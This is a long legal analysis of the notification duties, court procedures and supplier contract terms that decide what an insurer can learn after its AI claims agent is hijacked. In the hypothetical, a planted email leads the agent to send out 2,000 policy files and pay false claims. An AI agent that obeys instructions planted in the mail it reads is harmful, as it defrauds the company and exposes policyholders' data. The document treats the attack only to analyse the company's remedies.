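The United States has no general equivalent of DORA. State breach laws mostly protect the people whose data leaked, but they commonly also require a company that holds data it does not own to notify the owner of a breach. California and New York require this notice immediately after discovery. A vendor that discovers the theft must tell the insurer if the insurer has policyholders in either state and the theft exposed listed kinds of personal information, such as bank details or medical records. New York gives the insurer 30 days from discovery to tell the affected residents.

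The states' lists of protected information differ, and Merken and Scarcella note that no comprehensive federal law fills the gaps. Some federal statutes cover particular industries. Under HIPAA, the health privacy law, a "business associate" that handles health information for a health plan or hospital must report a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It must also identify each affected person as far as possible, so the health plan gets part of the record as well as notice. A health insurer that uses the pricing agent would benefit from this rule. A car insurer whose claims files contain medical reports generally would not, because it is not a health plan.

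A vendor that takes the full 60 days could comply with HIPAA and still inform the insurer a month after the developer deleted its copies.

Securities disclosures are meant for investors, and customers learn from them only incidentally. As Merken and Scarcella explain, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely financial effect. A large vendor would rarely consider an incident involving 2,000 of one customer's files material, and a privately held vendor doesn't have to make this disclosure. Merken and Scarcella add that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead people about security, for instance by concealing known weaknesses. That could deter a vendor from advertising a filter that doesn't work, but it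 doesn't give the insurer a right to an answer.

The table compares the main duties.

| Law | Trigger | Who owes what to whom, and when | Kind of fact | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 28 and 33(2) | Breach of personal data | Processor notifies the controller without undue delay and helps with its reports | Notice and record, sometimes cause | Incidents that expose, lose or alter no personal data |
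| DORA, Article 30 | An ICT incident for assistance; no incident necessary for audits | Supplier assists the financial company; the contract sets the timing | Potentially all three | Non-financial companies; audit rights for less important functions |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident or cyber threat | Supplier informs recipients of its service without undue delay, where appropriate | Notice and protective measures | Small vendors and those in other sectors |
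| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident in a product | Maker informs affected users; no limit in hours | Notice and protective measures | Agents that run only as an online service |
| Data Act | Customer switches supplier, or supplier imposes an unfair data term | Supplier hands over exportable data, often after two or three months | Record | Trade secrets and logs that nobody kept |
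| State breach laws | Exposure of listed personal information | Holder notifies the owner, immediately in California and New York | Notice | Incidents without listed information |
| HIPAA | Breach of health information | Business associate notifies the health plan or provider within 60 days | Notice and part of the record | Most insurers other than health insurers |

### The insurer's night as a series of deadlines

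Suppose the insurer is in the EU, it treats claims handling as a critical function, and NIS2 covers its vendor. A separate technical standard sets DORA's deadlines for reporting major incidents. The insurer must send its supervisor an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

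In the timeline below, hour 0 is 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and each company uses all the time the rules allow.

| Time | Event or deadline | Where the necessary facts are |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A manager notices the false payments; DORA's 24-hour limit starts | The insurer's payment log |
| Hour 1 | The insurer switches the agent off and calls the vendor; the vendor's NIS2 deadlines may start | The insurer's call |
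| Hour 3 | Staff find that policy files have left; the GDPR's 72 hours start | The insurer's mail server |
| Hour 5 | The insurer classifies the incident as major; DORA's four hours start | The insurer's estimates of losses and customers affected |
| Hour 9 | Initial DORA notification | The insurer |
| Hour 25 | The vendor's early warning under NIS2 | The vendor |
| Hour 73 | The vendor's fuller NIS2 notification | The vendor, possibly the developer |
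| Hour 75 | The insurer's GDPR notification | Mostly the insurer |
| Hour 81 | Intermediate DORA report | The insurer and the vendor |
| Day 30 | The developer may have deleted its copies | The developer |
| About day 34 | Final DORA and NIS2 reports, with the root cause | The vendor and the developer |

The insurer can meet the early deadlines on its own. For the first DORA notification, it can count the payments, estimate the loss and report that it has switched off the agent. The GDPR notification must describe the kind of breach, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the measures taken. The insurer should find most of that in the mail server and the policy database, and it can supply missing details later. If it notifies after 72 hours, it has to give reasons for the delay.

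Under the GDPR, the insurer must also tell policyholders about the breach if it is likely to put them at high risk, as the theft of medical reports and bank details would. Under DORA, a financial company must inform its clients without undue delay when a major incident affects their financial interests. The insurer can send both notices before it knows why the agent obeyed the email.

The final report is the difficult one because it is due about four days after the developer may have deleted the last copy of what its model received. In its first call to the vendor, the insurer should therefore ask for that copy to be preserved.

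The start of the GDPR deadline can also depend on the vendor. According to Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, the 72 hours begin when the controller is sufficiently certain that the incident affects personal data. If the agent had sent the files through an upload tool on the vendor's servers, the leak would not appear in the insurer's mail log. The insurer might then learn of it only when the vendor reported it days later, and the 72 hours would start at that point. The insurer would avoid a fine for lateness, but in the meantime 2,000 people would not know that a stranger had their files. The insurer should therefore ask on the first call whether the agent had any other way to send data out.

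If the incident involved the pricing agent and happened after December 2027, there could be an AI Act report in addition to these. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft template has a field for reports under other laws, so each authority could at least see that the incident had also been reported to the others.

The EU's Omnibus package has not changed the reporting deadlines in the GDPR, DORA or NIS2. Its AI part is law but moved only AI Act dates, and its data protection and cybersecurity part is still a proposal. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach to the authority from 72 to 96 hours and require a report only if a high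 risk is likely. The Commission's original proposal included the same extension, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. As of 24 November, negotiations were waiting for the Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

If the change became law, the insurer's GDPR notification would be due at hour 99 instead of hour 75. The insurer would still have to report, because the theft of medical files is likely to pose a high risk. The extra day would help it describe the leak more accurately, but both proposals concern the insurer's report to the authority and would not make the vendor answer sooner.

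The package could also reduce paperwork. Conventus Law explains that the Commission wants a single notification to satisfy several laws, including the GDPR, DORA and NIS2. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council prefers an entry point in each member state to one for the whole EU. Under either proposal, the insurer would not have to report the same incident on several forms.

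### Harm without a breach

Now suppose there was no attacker. After a model update, the claims agent misreads a policy clause and refuses 600 genuine claims overnight. It uses only the access the insurer gave it, and no file leaves the company. The insurer has to find and reverse every refusal, and the vendor may already know from another customer that the update caused the errors. Even so, hardly any of the notification duties clearly applies.

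The GDPR's breach rules don't apply, because the agent made wrong decisions without breaching security. The American breach laws don't apply either, because nobody obtained information they should not have. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, which don't include the agent's wrong decisions.

The insurer has a better argument under NIS2, which defines an incident as an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services (Springlex, 2024). The definition doesn't mention attackers or unauthorised access, so the insurer could say that a claims database full of wrong refusals has lost its integrity. The vendor would answer that integrity, in cybersecurity, means that nobody has tampered with the data, and that an authorised program recording a bad decision is an ordinary error. The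 vendor's reading seems closer to the law's purpose, though a supervisor could disagree.

DORA's definition of an ICT-related incident is less favourable to the insurer, because the event must compromise the security of the systems and also harm data or services. But the clause on assistance uses the undefined phrase "ICT incident", and the insurer could argue that this covers a malfunction with no security failure. A careful insurer would settle the point in the contract. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the insurer has audit rights even without an incident. The vendor's duty to report developments that might affect the agreed service level could also cover the faulty update, if the contract sets a level for correct decisions.

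A company outside finance has less to rely on. Suppose a planted email makes a retailer's refund agent pay 600 false refunds, again without exposing personal data. An attack clearly took place, but the retailer has no DORA terms, and the GDPR gives it no right to notice. If NIS2 covers the vendor, the retailer may get a warning "where appropriate", but otherwise the retailer has to rely on its contract.

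The GDPR does offer one indirect route when an agent makes decisions about people. If the agent refused a policyholder's claim without human involvement, the policyholder can ask the insurer for their data and for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. Article 28 requires the vendor to help the insurer respond to such requests as far as possible, so one request could oblige the vendor to help explain the refusal even without a security breach. The explanation would cover only that policyholder's claim, but the insurer could use it to check whether the other 599 refusals had the same cause.

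## Obtaining evidence through the courts

A supplier may ignore its duty to inform the insurer, or may have no such duty. If the dispute reaches court, a judge can order the supplier to hand over evidence, including internal emails and test results that no notification law covers. But lawsuits take months or years, and developers often delete their copies within about 30 days, so the evidence a judge can still obtain depends largely on what the insurer does in the first few days.

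### Document requests and subpoenas in the United States

If the insurer sues its vendor for breach of contract in an American federal court, each side can request relevant documents and data in a stage called discovery, as long as the request is proportionate to what is at stake. The vendor normally has 30 days to respond. It must also produce records under its "control", which generally include those it has a legal right to obtain from another company. If the vendor can download its request history from the developer, the insurer can ask for that as well.

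The insurer can also question the vendor's engineers under oath, which may be its best chance of learning the cause. A log might show that the vendor's filter let the planted email through, and an engineer's message from three months earlier might show that the vendor knew the filter skipped attachments but delayed fixing it.

The developer is not a party to this lawsuit, so the insurer would have to send it a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence. The developer can object that complying would be too burdensome or would expose trade secrets, and the insurer must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

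The developer might also invoke the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that bars some communications services from disclosing the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers AI models. In December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT logs in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*, a HeadTopics summary of CTV reports. But she was deciding only whether the public could see the logs, not whether OpenAI had to produce them. The insurer could avoid the question if the vendor, as the account holder, consented to disclosure.

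A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence even before anyone sues. The insurer should write to the vendor on the first morning and list the records to keep, so that the vendor cannot later claim it expected no dispute. If the vendor still lets an automatic routine delete the logs, and nothing can replace them, a judge can order measures to make up for the harm. The harshest sanctions, such as telling the jury to assume the lost logs were unfavourable to the vendor, require proof that the vendor meant to deprive the insurer of the evidence, not just that it was careless.

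The developer generally has no duty to preserve evidence for a dispute between other companies until it receives a subpoena or a court order. A letter from the insurer may persuade it to keep the evidence but usually doesn't require it to. Discovery normally cannot begin until the parties have met to plan it, often two or three months into the lawsuit, and by then the developer's copy of the evidence may be gone.

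The insurer could ask the judge for expedited discovery, as Apple did in a trade-secrets case against OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Blames Apple for iPhone Maker’s Trade Secret Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Apple sued in July and filed its request on 31 August. Apple alleged that the defendants had supplied very little after weeks of delay and that an OpenAI employee had told a colleague to destroy evidence. OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". At that pace, the insurer would miss a 30-day deadline.

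A deploying company might do better to sue the unknown attacker at once under the placeholder name "John Doe" and ask for permission to send early subpoenas. American courts often allow this when a plaintiff needs to identify an anonymous defendant. The judge might limit the subpoena to information that helps find the attacker, but the developer would at least have to keep whatever the subpoena covered.

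### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The best-known orders for AI logs come from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims, which a federal court in New York has combined. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order also covered data from companies that used OpenAI's API, except those with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

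The order shows that a court can override a developer's deletion schedule, even for customers who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The next dispute was over which logs OpenAI had to produce. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the news organisations first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Lee says this sample was 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which implies a total of about four billion, but he also writes of tens of billions. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

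Wang rejected that proposal in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Wang refused to reconsider, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings. Logs containing none of the plaintiffs' articles were still relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original works.

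Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the material. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed those details. The sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise logs.

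The newspapers could use an anonymised sample because they were looking for patterns, but the insurer needs every request from one account on one night, with the names intact, to tell whose file was sent out. Its request would be far smaller and would mostly concern its own customers, so the privacy objection would be weaker. The ruling that rejected OpenAI's keyword search would also help the insurer, although other courts don't have to follow it. If the vendor offered only the exchanges that ended in a payment, the insurer could reply that it also needs those in which the agent refused to pay, to find out what made the attack succeed.

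Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before the company had a filter to block the reproduction of protected texts. The order for the journal shows that discovery can reach well beyond technical records.

The news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. *Le New York Times accuse OpenAI d'avoir menti*, on the French technology site Developpez, reports a further allegation that OpenAI erased billions of records despite a legal duty to keep them. OpenAI denied breaching a preservation order,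 according to Moreno's later report, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). The sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs in its own defence, but the court does not appear to have ruled on them. On 2 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for the court to decide whether it could settle the copyright claims without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

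More than two years passed between the New York Times's lawsuit and Stein's ruling on the logs. A sanction would not restore anything OpenAI had deleted. If the insurer's vendor lost its logs and a court punished the vendor, the insurer might recover its money and still not know whether the agent was safe to restart.

### Evidence from companies caught up in a wrong

English courts can order a company to give a victim information even if the company did nothing wrong. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1973 House of Lords decision that required the customs authority to tell a patent owner who had imported a drug. The applicant must show that somebody arguably committed a wrong and that the applicant needs the information to pursue that person. The company must be likely to have the information and must have been mixed up in the wrong, not just a witness to it.

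In the hypothetical case, the attacker committed the wrong. The vendor and the developer, which ran the agent that carried it out, were mixed up in it, as was the bank that received the false payments. An English court can hear an urgent application within days, before any lawsuit begins, though the applicant usually pays the costs of the company asked for evidence.

The insurer could use the order to find out where the files went and who controls the accounts that received the money. A judge is less likely to make the vendor explain why its filter failed, because the insurer does not need that explanation to pursue the attacker. To investigate the cause, the insurer could use other English rules that allow early disclosure from a likely defendant and, once a lawsuit is under way, from outsiders with relevant documents.

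An American developer might dispute an English court's power over it. A British or European insurer can instead use a federal statute, section 1782, to ask an American court with authority over the developer for evidence to use in a foreign lawsuit. The judge can grant the request before the lawsuit has started if the insurer reasonably expects it, but can also refuse.

### The EU's new rule on withheld evidence

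Many courts in continental Europe order far less disclosure than American ones. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expands disclosure in claims about defective products. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and treats software as a product, including software that customers use only online. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date.

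Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a vendor might have to explain an agent's log entries as well as hand over a file of identifiers and times.

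If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product is defective. The burden then shifts to the defendant to prove that it is not, so withholding a damaging log may gain the defendant little.

The court must also presume a defect, even if the defendant has disclosed everything, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This could help people harmed by an AI agent whose behaviour nobody can fully explain.

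The insurer cannot use these rules for its own losses. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. The 600 false payments do not fit any of these categories, and neither does a leak of files alone.

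The Directive gives insurers one way to seek evidence, because it lets a company that has taken over an injured person's rights bring that person's claim. For example, an insurer might compensate a policyholder who became mentally ill after strangers read her medical file. If national law or a contract transfers her claim to the insurer, it could sue the vendor and ask for disclosure. It would recover only for her harm, but it might see evidence that also explains the false payments.

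### The insurer as defendant

The insurer could itself be liable as a manufacturer, though probably not for buying and using a vendor's agent. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that presents itself as one by putting its name on a product, and a company that develops a product for its own use. An insurer that offers its customers an agent under its own brand, or builds its own claims agent, may therefore have to answer a policyholder's lawsuit. So may one that substantially modifies a vendor's agent and then puts it into service.

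Suppose such an agent corrupts private photographs that a policyholder stored in the insurer's app. The policyholder could demand the agent's records. The insurer has to disclose only what is at its disposal, but without the vendor's logs it may be unable to rebut a presumption of defect. It also could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because Article 13 rules that out when a defect and a third party together cause the damage.

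After compensating her, the insurer could seek reimbursement from other liable companies under national law. The Directive does not clearly extend its disclosure rule to that second dispute, so the insurer would probably depend on ordinary procedure or its contract. It could also lose the right to reimbursement if a small enterprise supplied the defective software component and the insurer had agreed to waive that right. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to check whether their supplier contracts give them the information they would need to defend against such a claim.

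### Which states have adopted the Directive

The table shows Reed Smith's count from late summer 2026, updated for Germany. Other states may have moved since.

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
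| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as having implemented the directive, but Reed Smith cites a Lithuanian act by number and adoption date. Some states will miss the deadline. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the government had indicated that it would be on time. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a state writes it into national law, so claimants in late states may have to wait for the new disclosure rule.

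National versions also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to create new documents by compiling existing information. Finland's draft only lets courts decide how a party presents existing evidence, and does not allow fines for refusing. An agent's scattered logs would therefore be more useful to a claimant in Denmark, where a court could order the defendant to compile them.

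Germany's law gives courts the broadest power to obtain evidence from other companies. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that a court can order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and software providers, which could include the model's developer. A third party can refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and refusing does not trigger the presumption of defect. The claimant therefore has a reason to sue the developer as well, if the developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. For sensitive material such as source code or training data, the German court can appoint an independent expert. At first, the other side's lawyers can see the expert's work, but their client cannot.

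### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 that would have suited the insurer better. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage caused by AI systems. Companies as well as individuals could have brought claims. If the supplier had refused a request for evidence, a court could have ordered disclosure before a lawsuit. A court could also have ordered the supplier to preserve the evidence. But the disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, so they would have helped with the pricing agent and not the claims agent.

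The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026. Socialists and Greens called for new rules, while the centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the AI Act does not solve the insurer's problem, because it leaves enforcement mainly to public authorities.

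### Arbitration and the cost of a lawsuit

The insurer's contract with the vendor may require disputes to go to private arbitrators instead of a court. Arbitrators can order the vendor to produce documents, though often fewer than a court would, and some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator to order the vendor to preserve its logs. Getting documents from the developer is harder, because several American appeals courts have held that arbitrators can summon people or companies outside the arbitration to bring documents to a hearing but cannot make them hand over documents beforehand. The insurer cannot use Section 1782 either, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not cover private arbitration abroad.

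Arbitration is usually private, which is an attraction for both companies. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the judge allowed redactions only for advice about weapons and attacks. An insurer that sued in open court might have to reveal its own lapses as well as the vendor's.

The insurer lost at most 300,000 dollars on the false claims, and a full American lawsuit could cost more than it lost. A liability cap in the contract may also limit what it can recover. That may be why lawsuits by companies against their suppliers over failed agents are hard to find. The prominent 2026 cases concern copyright, trade secrets and harm to individuals. Some disputes over agents may be in arbitration, where outsiders would not see them.

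### Why courts cannot provide timely notice

If the plaintiff is patient and the logs have been preserved, a court can establish what an agent did, and it may establish why from internal documents and sworn testimony. But a company has to know that something went wrong before it can ask a court for evidence. If the planted email reached a second insurer on the same vendor's platform, that insurer would have no dispute and no reason to send a preservation letter until its own agent began paying false claims.

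## What supplier contracts promise

A contract can require a supplier to warn its customers before any dispute exists, and it can cover a claims agent that the EU AI Act mostly does not regulate. AI developers make little use of this freedom in their published standard terms. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify business customers of security breaches that affect personal data, but an agent's misuse of access its owner gave it may not count as such a breach.

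### Which events trigger notice

In the data processing addendum that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises to tell customers about a "Personal Data Breach" without undue delay. It defines this as a "breach of security leading to" the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data that OpenAI or its own suppliers process for the customer.

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) sets a firmer deadline for notice, 48 hours after Anthropic becomes aware, but applies more narrowly, because a "Security Breach" must be "a breach of Anthropic's security". Google's and Amazon's standard cloud terms have long tied notice to a breach of the company's own security, while Microsoft's definition is closer to OpenAI's.

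This wording determines whether the developer must warn anyone about the insurer's incident. If the vendor's agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's servers received requests from a valid account and answered them. Nobody broke into Anthropic, so there was no Security Breach under its definition. If the agent runs on an OpenAI model, the vendor could argue that there was a breach, because OpenAI's definition does not specify whose security must fail and OpenAI was processing the policy files as they passed through the model. OpenAI could reply that the disclosure happened at the insurer's mail server and that the copies on its own systems stayed safe. The vendor's reading is possible, but a company that needs a warning within hours should not depend on it.

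The 600 false payments probably do not meet either definition, because losing money is not a breach of personal data. OpenAI's published security measures include a response plan for any event that compromises the confidentiality, availability or integrity of its services, but OpenAI promises to notify the customer only of a Personal Data Breach.

The insurer's contract with the vendor may contain a similar definition. Here the insurer has a better case, since the attacker took over the vendor's product and the vendor's filter let the email through. The vendor would answer that the agent used the access the insurer had granted. Some software vendors also exclude incidents that the customer caused, and this vendor could argue that the insurer caused the incident by granting such broad access. A narrow definition can remove any contractual duty to report the payments, though not the vendor's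 duties under the GDPR.

### What the developers offer after a breach

The table compares the two developers' standard terms. Anthropic's liability and dispute terms come from its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026. OpenAI's warranty, liability and dispute terms come from the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses. The current version is dated 1 January 2026 and keeps the arbitration requirement and the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms.

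| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for notice | Breach of security affecting personal data that OpenAI or its suppliers process | Breach of Anthropic's own security affecting personal data |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, at most 48 hours |
| Content of the notice | No list | Where possible, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences and the measures taken |
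| Help with an investigation | Reasonable assistance with the customer's data protection duties | Reasonable cooperation with the customer's investigation of the breach |
| Duty to supply logs | None specified | None specified |
| Audits | At most once a year, where data protection law requires them; a summary of audit reports may replace them | Once in 12 months, more often after signs of non-compliance or if a regulator requires it |
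| Use of audit results | OpenAI's confidential information | Only for regulatory audits and checking compliance with the addendum |
| Warranty | "As is", apart from a promise that the services materially match their documentation | "As is" |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence and some other cases | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for indemnities |
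| Disputes | Up to 60 days of informal talks, then arbitration | 45 days of informal talks, then arbitration |

Anthropic promises more help when its own security fails. It must investigate the breach, and it waives its costs if the customer audits it in response. Notifying the customer of a breach does not count as admitting fault. These terms don't help a vendor whose agent followed instructions in a planted email if no servers were breached.

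The audit rights concern data handling. OpenAI allows an audit only if it is necessary to confirm that OpenAI processes personal data as agreed. An auditor could therefore check who had access to the policy files, but would have no clear mandate to ask why the model treated an email as an instruction. A customer that audited Anthropic could show the findings to a regulator that required the audit, but would need Anthropic's agreement to use them to support a claim for damages or satisfy its cyber insurer.

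Even a vendor that starts a formal dispute on the first morning may have to spend 45 or 60 days in informal talks before it can begin arbitration, and the developer may delete its copies of the evidence after 30 days. Anthropic's terms let the vendor ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows court orders only to stop abuse of the services or infringement of intellectual property, so a vendor on those terms would have to rely on the arbitrators' emergency powers or on OpenAI's willingness to keep the evidence.

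### Responsibility for the agent's actions

The developers' terms are much more specific about the customer's duties. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added a section on 30 September 2026 about autonomous agents, some of which it calls "dots". Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer decides what access and authority to give these agents and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share". The customer must set limits, review what the agents do, monitor its accounts and raise payment errors promptly with the bank.

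This division is partly sensible, because the customer decides whether an agent can open 2,000 files or only the one it is working on, and OpenAI cannot know which is appropriate. But the section gives the customer no matching right to information when the agent acts in a way nobody intended. Under the terms, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise "may be able to" see logs, and the customer has to work out the rest from its own systems.

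Some agents inside ChatGPT are made by other users. OpenAI or the creator can remove these agents at any time without notice, so the configuration a company needs to rerun one after an incident may no longer exist.

The section on autonomous agents appears to cover OpenAI's own agent products, so it may not apply to an agent that a vendor builds through the API. But a similar rule in OpenAI's general agreement makes that vendor responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its own users do. Anthropic also leaves customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose and when a person should review it.

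The liability caps make it hard for each company to recover its losses from its supplier. Suppose the insurer pays the vendor 150,000 dollars a year, and the vendor spends 40,000 dollars a year on the model. If both contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees, the insurer can recover at most 150,000 dollars from the vendor, and the vendor can recover at most 40,000 from the developer, even if the model caused the entire loss. If the insurer recovers the full 150,000, the vendor has to cover the other 110,000 itself, which a small company may be unable to do.

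A liability cap also affects how much the vendor can learn from the developer, though it is hard to say in which direction. A developer liable for at most $40,000 has little financial reason to have engineers spend weeks on one customer's incident, but it also has less to fear from telling the vendor what went wrong.

Lawsuits by outsiders give the vendor a different incentive. If a policyholder sues OpenAI over a leaked medical report, the 2025 agreement makes the vendor cover the costs of claims related to its application. Anthropic asks customers to cover claims related to their inputs, which included the text of the planted email. A vendor facing these costs may hesitate to give the insurer, or anyone else, documents that could be used in such a lawsuit.

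### What passes along the chain

*Addendum Claude* (2026) sets out extra data protection terms that BRYTER, a German software vendor, drafted for customers that use Claude models in its product BEAMON AI. The addendum is between BRYTER and its customer, and Anthropic, which runs the model, is not a party. The insurer is in the same position as BRYTER's customers, because any promises the developer made were to the vendor.

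OpenAI's 2025 agreement states that third parties have no rights under it. If OpenAI broke a promise to the vendor, the insurer could not sue on that promise and would have to persuade the vendor to act.

The confidentiality terms also limit what the insurer can learn. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the inputs and outputs are the vendor's confidential information, and Anthropic may share them only with its own staff, agents and advisers unless the law requires wider disclosure. An Anthropic engineer would need the vendor's permission to send the insurer the exchanges from that night. If Anthropic explained privately to the vendor why the model had obeyed the email, the explanation would probably be Anthropic's confidential information, and the vendor could not pass it to the insurer.

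But Anthropic's confidentiality terms don't stop the vendor from showing the insurer what its own software sent to the model and what came back. If the vendor refuses for another reason, such as protecting its system prompt, the insurer can propose a redacted copy.

The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad can require a developer to report a breach directly to the insurer. The version for a supplier that works for another company requires the recipient of the data to notify that supplier and, "where appropriate and feasible", the controller, which here is the insurer. Anthropic incorporates the clauses where the law requires them and gives them priority over its own terms. OpenAI applies the same version to data from the United Kingdom when its customer is a processor. The duty to notify the insurer covers only breaches of personal data, and a developer that doesn't know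 who the controller is can say that direct notice was not feasible. The vendor could prevent this by telling the developer in advance who the insurer is.

If a customer asks within 30 days of terminating its contract, Anthropic returns a copy of all the data the customer submitted that Anthropic still holds. The model's replies, including its requests to make payments, may not count as submitted data. However, the software that runs an agent commonly sends earlier replies back to the model with the next request, so the copy might still contain much of the night's sequence. This right applies only on termination. A vendor is unlikely to give up its model supplier to help one customer, but it could ask Anthropic for the same copy without terminating.

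Changes to a model are harder to track through these contracts. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires the company to notify customers of updates that materially reduce the functionality of its services. An update that leaves every function working but makes the model more likely to obey planted instructions would not clearly qualify. A vendor that doesn't hear about such an update can't report it to the insurer.

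The contracts may also restrict testing. The insurer wants the vendor to rerun the attack many times before the agent is restarted. OpenAI's customers may not bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations", and both developers prohibit reverse engineering. These rules are hardly meant to prevent a vendor from sending the model a copy of an email that a criminal already sent. But under the 2025 agreement, a customer that breaks them loses its protection against claims for indirect losses, so a careful vendor would get written permission before running hundreds of attacks.

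The two contracts may also run on different timetables. Anthropic can change its commercial terms 30 days after posting an update. If the vendor gives the insurer a three-year promise based on those terms, Anthropic could remove them in the second year. OpenAI's 2025 agreement protects customers better here, because updates generally do not apply to order forms signed earlier.

### Stronger terms that buyers already use

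Public buyers and financial companies have written better clauses. A group of public procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has produced model clauses that public bodies can choose to use when buying AI. The group updated them in March 2025, and there is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The high-risk version requires the supplier to help explain to an affected person how the system reached a particular decision, including the main factors behind it, if the buyer asks.

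That duty applies even without a security breach. It would help with 600 genuine claims that an agent wrongly refused, since each policyholder could ask why. It would help less with the overnight attack, where the insurer wants to explain payments to a fraudster. A private insurer can copy the clause and widen it to cover every action the agent took.

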